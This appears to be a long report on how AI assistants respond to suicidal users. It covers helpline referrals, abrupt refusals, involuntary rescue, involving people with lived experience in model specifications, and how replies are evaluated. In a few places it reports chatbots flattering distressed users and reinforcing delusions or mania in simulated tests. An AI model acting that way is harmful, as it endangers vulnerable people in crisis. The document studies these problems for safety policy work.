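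Skilled counsellors can't persuade everyone either. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 646 calls to the US Veterans Crisis Line during one week in 2010. About 16% of the calls ended unresolved or with the caller declining a referral. The review rated the study as having a high risk of bias.

In a warm handoff, the first helper connects the person directly to the next one, which removes some of the effort. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The finding is encouraging, but it concerns health services and young people who were not necessarily suicidal. A button that dials 988 would save the user a step, but they would still have to explain everything again to a stranger. The handoff might be better if the assistant also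 offered to pass on a short summary that the user had read and approved.

Another approach is to address people's reasons for not calling. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* describes a randomised trial testing whether a brief automated exercise about these barriers makes people more likely to contact the Dutch helpline. The participants are people whose answers to an online self-test indicate severe suicidal thoughts. The design follows an earlier study in Koko, a mental health app. If the exercise works, chatbots would seem to be missing a large opportunity, since only 2% of their replies asked about barriers.

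### What happens to people who call

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults an average of 13 days after they called one of 12 US crisis centres in 2020 and 2021. About half had attempted suicide before. Almost 98% said the call had helped, and 88% said it had stopped them from killing themselves (70% said a lot, 18% a little). Since the call, 41% had thought about suicide again.

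These figures probably make the service look better than it is. At the end of the call, counsellors invited people to take part, so anyone who hung up in anger was missing. They did not invite callers who needed emergency services, so the figures exclude cases of active rescue. There was also no comparison group, and suicidal feelings often ease within hours anyway.

In the study, callers who felt that the counsellor had listened, made them feel less alone and treated them as a partner in solving problems were much more likely to say that the call had helped a lot. They were also less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since. Peer supporters try to offer similar support, along with their own lived experience. Referrals to mental health services made no detectable difference to any outcome.

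Callers gave better reports when they thought the counsellor had explored their suicidal thoughts and understood their level of risk. This result counts against Mead and Hilton, who blamed standard safety questions for spoiling a crisis call. Direct questions about suicide don't seem to be the problem, at least when the counsellor is also listening.

Other research on phone lines has found similar results. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviewed nine studies of them, and all nine found less suicidal distress afterwards. But the studies measured distress in quite different ways, and less distress does not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

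A research letter in the medical journal JAMA compared actual US suicide deaths up to December 2024 with a projection based on trends before July 2022, when 988 replaced the older ten-digit number (AJMC, 2026). Among young people, the suicide rate was 11% below the projection, and the fall was steepest in states that answered more 988 calls, according to the Miami Herald's *Youth Suicides Declined After Creation of National Hotline*. The difference between states makes coincidence less likely. But states that answer more calls may also have better mental health services, and the projection can't account for everything else that changed after 2022. Jill Harkavy-Friedman of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention told Fortune (2026) that the result was "very heartening", but she wanted other researchers to replicate it.

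Helplines therefore seem worth recommending, even though a referral alone is a poor way to get people to use them. An assistant that stopped mentioning helplines because most people ignore them would fail the few who would have called.

### Being cut off

The claim that a hard stop can feel like rejection has weaker support. Ni and Yang use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a safety measure causes by suddenly ending an emotional conversation. They compare it to a therapist dropping a client without warning, which professional ethics forbids. Their evidence is mainly users' complaints, including a post on the Chinese social network RedNote by someone who had felt complete empathy from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. They present the idea as a hypothesis for others to test.

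Hard stops, where the assistant suddenly refuses to continue, could plausibly harm the people they are meant to protect. A person who has just admitted to wanting to die is likely to read the refusal as a judgement on them, whatever the developer intended. But nobody has measured how often this happens or whether it leads to more suicide attempts. The harm could also be smaller than that of a dangerous reply later in the conversation, which hard stops are mainly meant to prevent.

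Ni and Yang would replace the hard stop with a staged ending. The chatbot would acknowledge the person's distress, explain in plain words that its rules limit what it can discuss, offer two to four next steps, and take responsibility for the limit so that the user does not feel at fault. Some of this is very good, such as the short, kind line "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you." However, the full sequence has about ten stages, far too many for someone in immediate danger. In the last stage, the chatbot invites the user to come back and keep building on their progress, which could encourage them to rely on it instead of other people.

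### Fear of police and hospital

Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs 988, allows counsellors to contact emergency services only as a last resort, when a caller at imminent risk can't or won't act to stay safe, or when an attempt is under way. In a paper for Vibrant, *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, Drapeau (2024) examined nearly two million calls from late 2019 to 2023. Counsellors sent emergency services on 2.0% of them. Callers had agreed in 16,779 cases and had not agreed in 16,402, so counsellors sent emergency services without consent on at least one call in 120. In the remaining 5,578 cases the responders could not find the person, and the records don't show whether the caller had agreed.

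When counsellors considered callers at imminent risk, centres sent emergency services with the caller's consent in about a quarter of cases and without it in about another quarter. These proportions are rough because centres reported rescues and imminent-risk calls separately, and many stopped reporting during the period. Centres also follow the rule differently. In a 2007 sample, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%.

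Many more people fear active rescue than experience it. Drapeau cites a 2023 poll in which 41% of US adults worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, and 40% worried about forced hospital care. Reassuring a suicidal user that active rescue happens on fewer than one call in a hundred would be accurate but misleading, because people who intend to act soon have the most reason to fear it, and they are also the people a helpline most needs to reach.

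The same people may want somebody to come. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,531 Californian adults and asked 250 of them what would matter in deciding whether to contact 988 for themselves or someone else. About 71% said it was very important that mental health professionals would come if someone was at imminent risk, and 62% said it was very important that the person would not go to jail. People may object to police and force more than to a visit. But the respondents were members of the general public, and many were probably imagining a call about someone else.

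Neither survey shows how many people stay silent because of this fear. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024) draws on hotline users' experiences of involuntary hospital care, which it describes as "a jail by another name". The account isn't neutral, since Trans Lifeline rejects rescue without consent, but it helps explain why a caller might lie about having a plan.

Evidence also supports active rescue. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened in on calls to 13 US crisis centres. In 33 of the calls, a suicide attempt was already under way, and counsellors sent emergency services in only six of them. In eight, the caller changed their mind, but in ten the counsellor started no rescue. The Lifeline wrote its rules on imminent risk in response to findings like these.

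AI companies have mostly stayed out of this dispute by not sending emergency services to suicidal users. But 988 can send emergency services, and an assistant that recommends it should say so if a user asks.

### After involuntary hospital care

Rescue without consent can lead to involuntary hospital care, whose effects are hard to measure. People who leave psychiatric hospitals have very high suicide rates, but they were already at high risk when they were admitted, so simply comparing them with everyone else gives little evidence of the hospital's effect.

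*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing people assessed for involuntary care by different doctors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Chance largely determined which doctor a person saw, and some doctors committed people more readily than others. Among people whom some doctors would have committed and others would not, involuntary hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose over the next three months. Lost work and housing may explain part of this. The result comes from one county and applies only to these borderline cases. Someone in the middle of a suicide attempt probably isn't one of them, because every doctor would probably commit that person.

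Nev Jones and colleagues interviewed 40 young people who had been hospitalized involuntarily. Many said the experience had damaged their trust, and some had since hidden suicidal feelings from clinicians they were still seeing. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but they support the claim that forced care can lead people to hide suicidal feelings.

The argument against scripts gives good reason not to rely on referrals alone, some reason to avoid hard stops, and strong reason to keep involuntary rescue for the clearest emergencies. But it doesn't show that an assistant should leave people alone with their suicidal thoughts.

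### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg's death is a strong argument for more intervention. She confided for months in "Harry", a therapist persona in ChatGPT, and died by suicide in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found the conversations on Sophie's laptop, and Sophie's mother, Laura Reiley, shared the nearly 1,800 pages with NPR.

ChatGPT recommended 988, but it is unclear whether Rottenberg ever contacted it. Her case therefore supports the claim that referrals alone often fail. It also shows the danger of concluding that an assistant should simply listen, since Harry listened and neither her family nor her therapist learned that they needed to act.

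A peer supporter would probably have asked why she couldn't tell her therapist. If she feared going to hospital, they could have talked about what therapists have to report and what they can keep private. If she feared upsetting her parents, they could have worked out how to start the conversation. A peer supporter might also have admitted being frightened, and told her that it was too much for one person to carry. They would have noticed if she stopped turning up.

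A peer supporter might still have kept her secret. Many peer services promise confidentiality, and some would not have contacted her family without her consent even in an emergency. But a good supporter would have discussed the secrecy with her, and an assistant could do that too. Over 1,800 pages there must have been calmer days when it could have asked who else knew, and asked again the following week.

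Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but many people hide suicidal thoughts even without a chatbot's influence. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) cites one study in which 45% of people who died by suicide had told anyone, directly or indirectly, that they were considering it.

### People who credit a chatbot with saving their lives

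*Chatbots and Suicide*, by Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who has been suicidal herself, includes accounts from people who say chatbots helped them. A woman who had lost her partner to suicide said ChatGPT saved her life because she could admit to being suicidal without anyone calling the police. Another told the Boston Globe that it had stopped her from killing herself several times. In one study Freedenthal cites, 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had prevented them from attempting it.

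An anonymous software engineer described setting an alarm to go off every three minutes so that she only had to survive until the next one. When she could no longer bear it, she showed ChatGPT her suicide note. It replied that the note was full of lies and argued against each of her reasons for dying, using things she had said in earlier conversations. Mead and Kuno would recognise this as Fred's mistake with Joe, and Miller and Rollnick would expect it to backfire, but she believes it kept her alive. Perhaps the detail persuaded her that something had paid attention to her life, or perhaps some people in extreme danger want another voice to argue for them.

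These accounts deserve the same respect as Reiley's. They are good evidence of what people valued, and they show that avoiding police involvement can be part of the appeal. They can't show how many lives chatbots have saved, because nobody knows what each person would have done otherwise, and people who died after similar conversations can't post about them. Deaths linked to chatbots are also hard to interpret, since some of those people might have died anyway. Freedenthal counted 11 such deaths by December 2025, but we can't calculate the net effect without knowing how many lives chatbots have saved.

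### Why "call 988" is not a safety plan

Saltz and Leibowicz point out that "call 988" is not a safety plan. A plan also covers the person's own warning signs, what has helped before, whom they could be with, and how to keep away from anything they might use to harm themselves. A crisis line is one entry near the end. A person who won't call it can still use the rest of the plan, which they wouldn't have if they had been given only a number.

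Reports from Gould's callers give some support for planning. Among those who had made a plan with the counsellor for a future crisis, 73% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, compared with 57% of those without one. Callers who were already calmer may have found it easier to make a plan, and the plans had no clear effect on whether suicidal thoughts came back. Still, a plan could plausibly help someone survive suicidal thoughts without preventing them.

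Ajmani and colleagues want assistants to prepare people for human contact before expecting them to seek it. They borrow from a model of behaviour change in which people first consider acting, then prepare, then act. Someone in crisis may be considering both suicide and getting help at the same time. Responding with a helpline number treats them as ready to act. In a "bridge conversation", the assistant would start earlier, for example by asking whether there is someone they could go to tomorrow. Breathing exercises can make reaching out easier, but in this model they are only preparation.

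The proposal has drawbacks. Companies would collect more private information through these conversations than through a banner, so Ajmani and colleagues want them to keep very little of it and never train models on it. They acknowledge that people on low incomes may depend on AI most, and would therefore suffer most if it failed to connect them with human support. A person whose family is the source of the danger may need to be connected with someone else, or may need more time.

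### A conversation after a refused helpline

Suppose a woman in the United States tells an assistant that she has thought about killing herself most nights this month. The assistant might reply: "I'm so sorry it's been this bad. Are you thinking of acting on it tonight? You can call or text 988 to reach a crisis counsellor, and we can keep talking either way." This reply largely satisfies both crisis policy and peer principles, because it gives her the referral that state laws require and she doesn't have to accept it to keep talking. Someone reading the peer guidelines strictly might count the question about tonight as an assessment, but a worried friend would ask it too.

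She says she isn't planning anything tonight and won't call a hotline because the last one sent police to her door. The assistant writes: "That sounds frightening. I won't keep repeating the number. Was it only the police, or did the call itself make things worse?" Peer supporters and suicide prevention trainers would both want to understand her refusal. Requiring the number in every reply would conflict with peer principles here and gain little, since she has already seen it. If she asks whether the police could come again, the assistant should tell her that this is uncommon, but that counsellors can send help without consent if they believe a caller is about to act.

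She writes that it was the police, and that the only person she would tell is her sister, who has a new baby and enough to worry about. The assistant replies: "She may well be tired. If she were the one awake tonight, would you want to know? I can help you write her a couple of lines, and you can decide whether to send them. I'm an AI and can't check on you tomorrow, so it matters that somebody can." The assistant takes her fear of being a burden seriously without agreeing that she is one. It also encourages her to contact another person, which is an aim of crisis policy, and leaves the decision to her.

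She drafts the message but doesn't send it. The assistant asks what has got her through other bad nights, and whether there is anything at home she has thought of using and could put out of reach. Her answers begin a safety plan. Crisis scripts and peer support can both allow for this, as long as the assistant doesn't make the plan a condition of talking.

Then she writes that she can't do this any more and is going to end her life now. The assistant should be brief: "I said I'd stop mentioning 988, but you could die tonight, and I want you to live. Please call or text 988 or call 911 now, and get away from anything you could use. Can you ring your sister while we're talking? I can't call anyone for you." A peer supporter could say nearly all of this. Returning to the helpline is honest because the danger has changed, and the assistant explains why it is going back on what it said.

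If she still refuses, the company should keep the conversation open and offer to connect her directly to a crisis worker. Better wording can't settle whether it should also alert someone else. If she had earlier named her sister as a trusted contact, alerting her sister would follow a decision she made when she was calmer. Without that consent, contacting her sister or the emergency services would override her wishes. It might save her life, but it might also bring back the police she was afraid of, possibly to the wrong address, on the basis of a text conversation. Peer services disagree among themselves about such cases. Whichever rule a company adopts, it should tell users before they confide in the assistant, including those who would want someone to come.

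## How people with lived experience can help write model specifications

Peer support services disagree about whether to contact a relative or call an ambulance against a person's wishes, and so do people who have been suicidal. An AI company still has to choose, and its model specification is one place where it records such choices. Company staff write these specifications, and the mental health advice they get comes mostly from clinicians and researchers.

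### Why involve them

The best reason to involve people with lived experience is that they know about effects nobody else sees. A woman in Mead and Hilton's paper thanked the hotline worker, hung up and fell apart, so only she knew that the call had failed. Similarly, if a user stops replying after a chatbot gives a helpline number, an engineer can't tell from the logs whether the user rang it, fell asleep or gave up on asking for help.

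People in crisis also bear the consequences of the rules, while the staff who write them mostly don't. A company's rules have less legitimacy when the people they affect most had no part in writing them.

The claim about knowledge has limits, because surviving a crisis doesn't teach anyone what helps other people. The software engineer who credits ChatGPT's rebuttal of her suicide note with keeping her alive can't know that a similar reply would help someone like Joe. Survivors also can't know how a different reply would have affected them, and no one can ask the people who died.

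One person's account is enough to show that a reply can drive someone away, and drafters need to know that before they write the rule. Finding out how often it happens takes surveys and trials. Clinicians also generalise from a limited group, the patients who came and kept coming. A person with lived experience may also have heard many accounts besides their own, for example by running suicide support groups for ten years.

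Lived experience also doesn't teach people how software works. UMass Chan Medical School's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Suicide Prevention and Mental Health Support* (2026) is a tip sheet for researchers by a Lived Experience Advisory Board. Much of its advice is good. The board opposes daily reminders to use an AI tool because they can lead people to rely on it rather than on other people. It also suggests that someone who keeps seeking reassurance may do better with ways to manage the anxiety. But the tip sheet says AI tends to use information only from the same day or the previous few hours, which was already out of date for assistants with long-term memory. The board wants people with technical training, mental health experts and people with lived expertise to work on responses together, and this mistake is a good reason to do so.

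People who bear the consequences of a model's rules should have a say in them, but they may not be the people a company would think of inviting. ChatGPT's rules have little effect on someone who attempted suicide in 1998 and has never used a chatbot. They have much more effect on a teenager who talks to it every night, or on a friend who may receive an alert. People with a lot at stake have a strong claim to be heard, but a weaker claim to decide alone. For example, someone who dreads the police might vote against every form of rescue, including one that a stranger would have welcomed.

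Inviting people with lived experience to help write a specification is not enough to make its rules legitimate. Twelve people chosen by a company represent only themselves, and their involvement could make a rule look more widely accepted than it is. A user who dislikes the rule has more reason to accept it if they can find out who took part, what those people objected to and why the company decided as it did.

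### Consultation, co-design and decision-making power

Suppose a company needs a rule on how often its assistant should repeat a helpline number after a user declines it. In consultation, the company writes a draft and asks people for comments. In co-design, people who have refused helplines work with staff from the start, before anyone has defined the problem. They might say that the number of repeats hardly matters and that the first offer needs to explain what happens on the call. They can approve or block the rule only if they have decision-making power. Otherwise, the company can discard even a carefully co-designed draft at a final review that none of them attends.

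Suicide prevention organisations are still working out how to share power with people who have lived experience. At an Australian conference in April 2026, Scarth, Hetrick and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Design in suicide prevention*, offered a workshop on moving "beyond consultation and tokenism" to partnership and power sharing. AI developers can easily seek people's input without sharing power with them. Spring Health, a mental health company, promised that people with lived experience would have input into VERA-MH, its benchmark for mental health chatbots, but its description of the body that would govern the benchmark listed clinicians, ethicists, researchers and industry experts.

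The comicboarding workshops in New Jersey are a good example of co-design with people technology companies rarely reach. Peng and colleagues note that many users of peer-run services live with poverty, unstable housing, low literacy and limited internet access, and that people in these communities may feel unqualified to shape a technical system. An online form inviting comments on a model specification would miss most of them. The researchers also left open the possibility that peer services should resist these tools altogether, an option that a company consulting on its own product is unlikely to leave open.

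A company could adapt the method to a specification. A clause such as "respect the user's autonomy" is hard to argue with because it is vague. A comic strip could show a man typing at two in the morning that he doesn't want a helpline, followed by an empty speech bubble for the assistant's reply. Participants would fill in the bubble, then draw what the man does next. They could discuss him without having to describe their own crises. Staff would then have to turn conflicting replies into a rule. A good deal can get lost at this step, so participants would need to see the rule before it became final.

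### What the companies have arranged

The companies' own announcements show who advises them. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes its council and its network of clinicians. Anthropic described its partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) in December 2025. Saltz and Leibowicz give the fullest account of the Partnership on AI workshop. None of these accounts mentions giving people with lived experience a vote or paying them.

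| Arrangement | People with lived experience | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert council | OpenAI introduces no member this way | Advises and asks questions |
| OpenAI's clinician network | OpenAI describes clinicians and researchers | Helps shape model behaviour and policies, and tests replies |
| Anthropic and IASP | Included, number not given | Shares guidance for training, product design and evaluation |
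| Partnership on AI workshop | Included, number not given | Discussed good practice, with no power to bind companies |

OpenAI's council had eight original members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. OpenAI describes them by their careers in research, clinical work or public health. It did not say it had appointed anyone for having been through a crisis, though some members may have been through one and kept it private. Members' feedback shaped the tone of the messages that parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress, but OpenAI keeps the final say, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

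In-house experts at Anthropic help decide what Claude should and shouldn't do in sensitive conversations. An International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP) group includes clinicians, researchers and people who have coped with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. IASP's *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* also describes a taskforce with lived-experience members, whose perspectives are meant to shape every area of the taskforce's work.

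People with lived experience could help decide how much a model should disagree with a user in distress. Anthropic, for example, trained a small model, Haiku 4.5, to push back against users, found in testing that this could feel excessive, and reduced the tendency in the larger Opus 4.5. When both models then continued older conversations in which Claude may have been flattering the user, Haiku corrected course in 37% of them and Opus in 10%. Clinicians and engineers can measure that difference, but the measurement doesn't show how much disagreement a distressed person can use. Mead and Hilton, who complained of helpers watching every word, might have wanted more of it than a cautious company would.

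### The Partnership on AI workshop

More than 50 people attended the workshop at OpenAI's offices in New York on 5 and 6 March 2026. They included people with lived experience of suicide and self-harm, and the organisers had also consulted some beforehand. These conversations influenced the primer, which records worries about active rescue and involuntary hospital stays.

The organisers used a modified Chatham House Rule, which let participants repeat what they heard but required consent to attribute it to a person or organisation. This protects someone who hasn't told their employer about a suicide attempt. But outsiders can't tell whether a recommendation came from a survivor or a company, or whether any survivor opposed it. Publishing objections without names would still protect participants while losing much less information.

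The choice of venue also matters a little. A person who blames ChatGPT for making a crisis worse would have had to say so as OpenAI's guest. But the staff who could change the product were in the room, as they rarely are at a meeting in a community centre.

After the workshop, Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* set out plans for a standing advisory group and for three to five recommended practices "where consensus exists". Starting there is sensible because companies can act quickly on points of agreement. But nearly everyone already agrees that an assistant should offer a crisis service. The experience of people who have been suicidal matters most on contested questions, such as whether to alert somebody without consent, and a search for consensus will tend to leave those out. Partnership on AI's follow-up, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*,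 lists one of these questions as unsolved: how to design a handoff for users who would rather talk to the AI.

Participants at the workshop strongly agreed that future work should centre affected users, such as at-risk adolescents, in designing solutions. Other groups have started to include affected users in related work. Stanford HAI, a university institute, invited patient advocates to a policy workshop in June 2026. The National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), an American charity, has focused on evaluation through a platform called MindBench.AI. The Massachusetts advisory board had the clearest authorship, since it is listed as the first author of its non-binding tip sheet, followed by eight individuals.

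### Whose experience counts

Suicide prevention researchers often use the term "lived experience of suicide" to cover people who have attempted suicide, people who have considered it, carers and the bereaved. A company that consults one person from this category could mistakenly believe it had heard from all four groups.

People who are grateful for forced intervention can report that they refused help and were later glad to have been overruled. Some of them would be dead under a strict consent rule. They may be reluctant to speak in groups where most members were harmed by hospitals and see gratitude as giving in. People harmed by forced care can report that being overruled left them worse off. Neither group can know what would have happened otherwise, and one group's experience does not invalidate the other's. A panel recruited only through a psychiatric survivors' organisation, or only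 through a hospital's patient council, would give a company a misleadingly clear answer.

People who never sought services are the hardest to find. Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. A charity's mailing list or a clinic's waiting room won't reach many of them. Some of them already use an AI company's product, so the company could reach them by inviting a random sample of adult users to take part. It shouldn't choose people based on conversations that software flagged, because the invitation would then reveal what the company knew about them, possibly to a partner looking at the same screen.

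Bereaved families have a different kind of knowledge, of what it was like not to be told. According to NPR, Laura Reiley and her husband decided against a lawsuit after their daughter's death, and Reiley, a journalist, campaigns for the industry to change. Other families are suing AI companies. They can hardly sit on the defendant's advisory panel, but leaving them out would remove some of the most critical voices, so an independent body would have to collect their views. Families also can't speak for the person who died on every point. A parent may reasonably wish that someone had called them, but their child may have had reasons to want someone else called first.

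Whiteside is a psychologist who has herself been suicidal. Companies will want people with both kinds of experience because they can speak to clinicians in clinical terms. A panel made up entirely of such people would still miss the view of someone whose main contact with psychiatry was in a locked ward.

### How to record dissent and set a default

An advisory group that has to produce one recommendation will tend to understate its disagreements. Crowe, a firm that reported on public consultation events for an Irish suicide reduction policy, wrote separate sections on where groups' priorities differed and on what each group alone had contributed. For each disputed clause, a company could similarly publish the rule, the main objection in the objectors' own words, the kind of experience behind that objection, the company's reasons for its decision, and the evidence that would change its mind.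 It could also set a review date to keep a temporary compromise from becoming permanent.

Voting is a poor way to settle these disputes because the result depends on whom the organisers recruited. If eight of ten members have been harmed by police visits, an eight-to-two vote is weak evidence about users in general. Votes are more useful for showing that a disagreement exists and roughly who is on each side.

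Where users can safely choose for themselves, the group only has to agree on a default. Some people want the assistant to keep mentioning a helpline, because it took several offers before they rang. Others would close the app at the second mention. The default could be one offer, then another if the danger rises, with a setting for people who want more reminders. While the danger is low, offering too often or too rarely does fairly little harm. Either mistake can do much more harm when someone is about to act, so users shouldn't be able to turn off the later offer.

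Contacting someone without consent is harder. An opt-in setting respects people who fear such contact, but it would miss a person in a first crisis who probably never opened the settings. Automatic contact would reach that person but also expose others to contact they had good reason to avoid. Asking every adult user to choose when they aren't in crisis would reduce the problem. Some people will ignore the question, so the company will still have to choose a default for them and say openly which group it fails.

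OpenAI is right that it remains responsible for its decisions. A panel can't take on a company's legal duties or vote to drop a referral that California or New York requires. But a company could agree to either adopt a panel's lawful recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing. That would be useful where safety and revenue conflict, because a company can easily ignore an adviser who raises the conflict in private. Psychiatric Times argues in its interview with Whiteside that a safer chatbot would be less engaging and therefore less profitable.

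### Payment, safety and tokenism

A psychiatrist and a former psychiatric patient on the same panel should get the same rate for the same work, including the hours they spend reading drafts. Giving the psychiatrist a consultant's fee and the former patient a gift card shows that the company values the psychiatrist's knowledge more. Some people on disability benefits could lose money by accepting a fee, so organisers should check the rules first and offer other forms of payment. Money from an AI company can also make people cautious, so an independent body could hold the budget, and contracts should leave participants free to criticise the result in public.

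Nobody should have to describe their crisis in order to take part. Organisers can circulate examples in advance with a warning, leave out details of methods, and pay people who withdraw. They also need to decide what they will do if a participant becomes suicidal during the project, and tell everyone before it starts. A project that drafts rules on consent would violate that principle if it sent police to a participant without having mentioned the possibility. The UMass Chan Medical School board wants people from the full range, from acute to chronic suicidal despair, although excluding everyone who still has suicidal thoughts would be safer for the organisers. People can judge for themselves whether it is a good time to take part, and say whom the organisers should call if it turns out not to be.

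Tokenism is often polite. Organisers invite one survivor to give a talk, then leave the drafting to professionals. Partnership on AI thanked people who had "bravely shared the story of their lived experience", which is kind but treats their contribution differently from a professional's. Inviting several people makes it easier for them to disagree with the professionals and with each other. They should be able to add items to the agenda and see which of their changes were kept. Penney's history of paid peer work also suggests a slower risk, that people who stay inside an institution for years may start to write the way it does.

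### Five illustrative clauses

The following clauses are examples based on the peer support principles. No panel has written or approved them, and a real panel would probably change them a good deal.

> 1. When a user describes distress without asking for anything, the assistant finds out what they want before it suggests what to do. It answers direct requests, and it gives urgent safety information without waiting.

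People who are too exhausted to answer questions, like the person who needed help to get out of bed, might object. Offering them two possibilities, as in the reply to the user who had lost their job, would help. A clinician might worry that asking will delay something important, and the last sentence is meant to address that concern.

> 2. The assistant never states or implies that it has lived through distress, treatment or recovery. It may pass on real people's accounts if it makes clear that they are other people's.

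Users of companion apps may say that they chose a character with a past and know it is invented. Novelists will want an exception for fiction, and could have one as long as the writer isn't using the story as support in their own crisis. The Massachusetts board might find the clause too weak. It advises against giving an AI a name, because a name makes users feel they are talking to a real person even after they have been told otherwise. Its advice would have ruled out "Harry", although users can always invent a name themselves.

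> 3. The assistant offers a crisis service when it sees signs of suicide risk. If the user declines, it asks once what puts them off, keeps talking, and offers again if the danger rises or the user asks.

A bereaved parent, or someone who rang a helpline only after the fifth mention, might think one offer is far too few. A user who has just said no could find the question intrusive, and a company's lawyers would probably prefer a helpline number in every reply because that is easier to prove in court. The clause also depends on the assistant noticing that the danger has risen, and models still sometimes miss subtle signs.

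> 4. When a conversation turns to suicide, the assistant tells the user whether software or people may review it and whether anyone could be alerted. It never promises secrecy that the company can't guarantee.

Some people will stop talking when they read this, and a family might reasonably prefer them to keep talking. People who have been caught out by a hidden rule would answer that they stopped talking for years afterward. A model that runs inside another company's app doesn't know that company's monitoring rules unless the developer provides them, so the clause would also need to require developers to supply them. When someone is in immediate danger, the model should give the emergency number before the explanation.

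> 5. No one contacts emergency services or another person about a user's suicide risk on an AI system's judgement alone. If the user has named a contact in advance, a trained person reviews the case before any alert.

This clause governs the company more than the model, so it belongs in the company's published policies as well as in the specification. The Massachusetts board takes the same position on ambulances and police because, it says, AI can't accurately assess acute suicide risk. People who are alive because somebody overruled them may object that a human volunteer on a phone line is guessing too, and that someone could die while waiting for a reviewer. Some bereaved families would want an alert even if the user had named nobody. People harmed by forced care might object that the clause still allows a reviewer to send emergency services to someone who has refused them. A panel would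 have to decide whether to forbid this, and some of its members would have good reason to record their dissent either way.

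## How people with lived experience can help evaluate responses

A panel can agree on a clause without knowing whether the model follows it or whether people are better off when it does. Testing the model is fairly easy. Finding out how people fared afterward is much harder, and a high test score doesn't show that they were helped.

### How a test works

To test the clause about users who refuse helplines, a company's testers need messages to send to the model. They can write these themselves, take them from public forums, or have a second AI model play a user in distress and respond to the assistant's replies. They also need a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply, such as whether the assistant asks why the user doesn't want to call. Human raters or an AI grader then mark each reply against the rubric, and the testers combine the marks into a score.

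Choices at every stage of an evaluation affect the score. A test made of single messages can't show whether an assistant nags someone who has already said no. A simulated user can say no, but may give in more easily than a real person would. An AI grader can mark far more replies than people can, but it will apply the rubric it is given even if that rubric is poor.

Transluce used this method on a large scale in the evaluation it published in August 2026. It created 157 simulated users, had them talk to 77 versions of AI models, and used AI graders to look for 14 behaviours. Because the users were simulated, no real person in crisis received a bad reply, and Transluce could test every model with the same user. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the relevant conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

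### Who sets the standard

Professionals write most of the rubrics. More than 30 clinical experts helped Transluce define its 14 behaviours. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The test covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Physicians wrote the rubrics behind *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), and clinicians reviewed it. According to GeekWire, trained clinicians marked the replies in Mpathic's role plays, and could credit a reply for something helpful while penalising it for something harmful.

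Clinicians are a sensible choice for evaluating responses on many criteria. They know, for example, that asking someone about suicide doesn't plant the idea. Some may have been through a crisis themselves, but they are less likely than people with lived experience to know how a reply reads to someone who has had police come to their door during a crisis.

Saltz and Leibowicz report broad agreement at the Partnership on AI workshop that companies should not be the only ones measuring their own systems against their own rubrics. A company has little reason to write a criterion that its own product would fail, though outsiders can look for gaps in OpenAI's MentalHealthBench because it is open.

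### Therapists playing suicidal users

For *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 American therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in July 2025. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, one per message, such as a past suicide attempt, a stay in a psychiatric hospital or a feeling of hopelessness. The participants worded each disclosure themselves and marked the reply for five behaviours before writing the next message. They marked 829 replies in total.

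The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to reach out to someone. It named a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking in only 14%. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the client mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% in reply to a first message and 0.8% in reply to a seventh.

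Judd and colleagues interpret this as the model withdrawing from people as they disclose more risk, which could feel like rejection. The design can't quite establish that, because every message added a risk factor, so risk rose as the conversation got longer. The model might have stopped inviting people to continue in any long chat, even one about an everyday topic such as moving house. Only one therapist marked each reply, and OLMo is weaker than the assistants most people use. Judd and colleagues also acknowledge that therapists may differ a good deal from the people who turn to chatbots in a crisis, so the marks can't show how a reply would affect those people.

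The invitation to continue is the closest of the five behaviours to peer support. A team led by João Santos had used the same list to test six chatbots, and Saltz and Leibowicz report that few of the chatbots consistently kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues re-analysed that team's ratings and found that raters agreed most on whether a reply named a specific resource (0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and least on whether it recognised the risk (0.64). Referrals are easy to count consistently, which may be one reason tests rely on them so much.

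### A crisis dataset with lived experience on the team

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) has academics with lived experience among its authors. Together with psychologists and practitioners, they defined six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and risk-taking, and wrote a five-point scale for judging replies to each. They then drew 2,252 messages from 12 public collections of mental health conversations.

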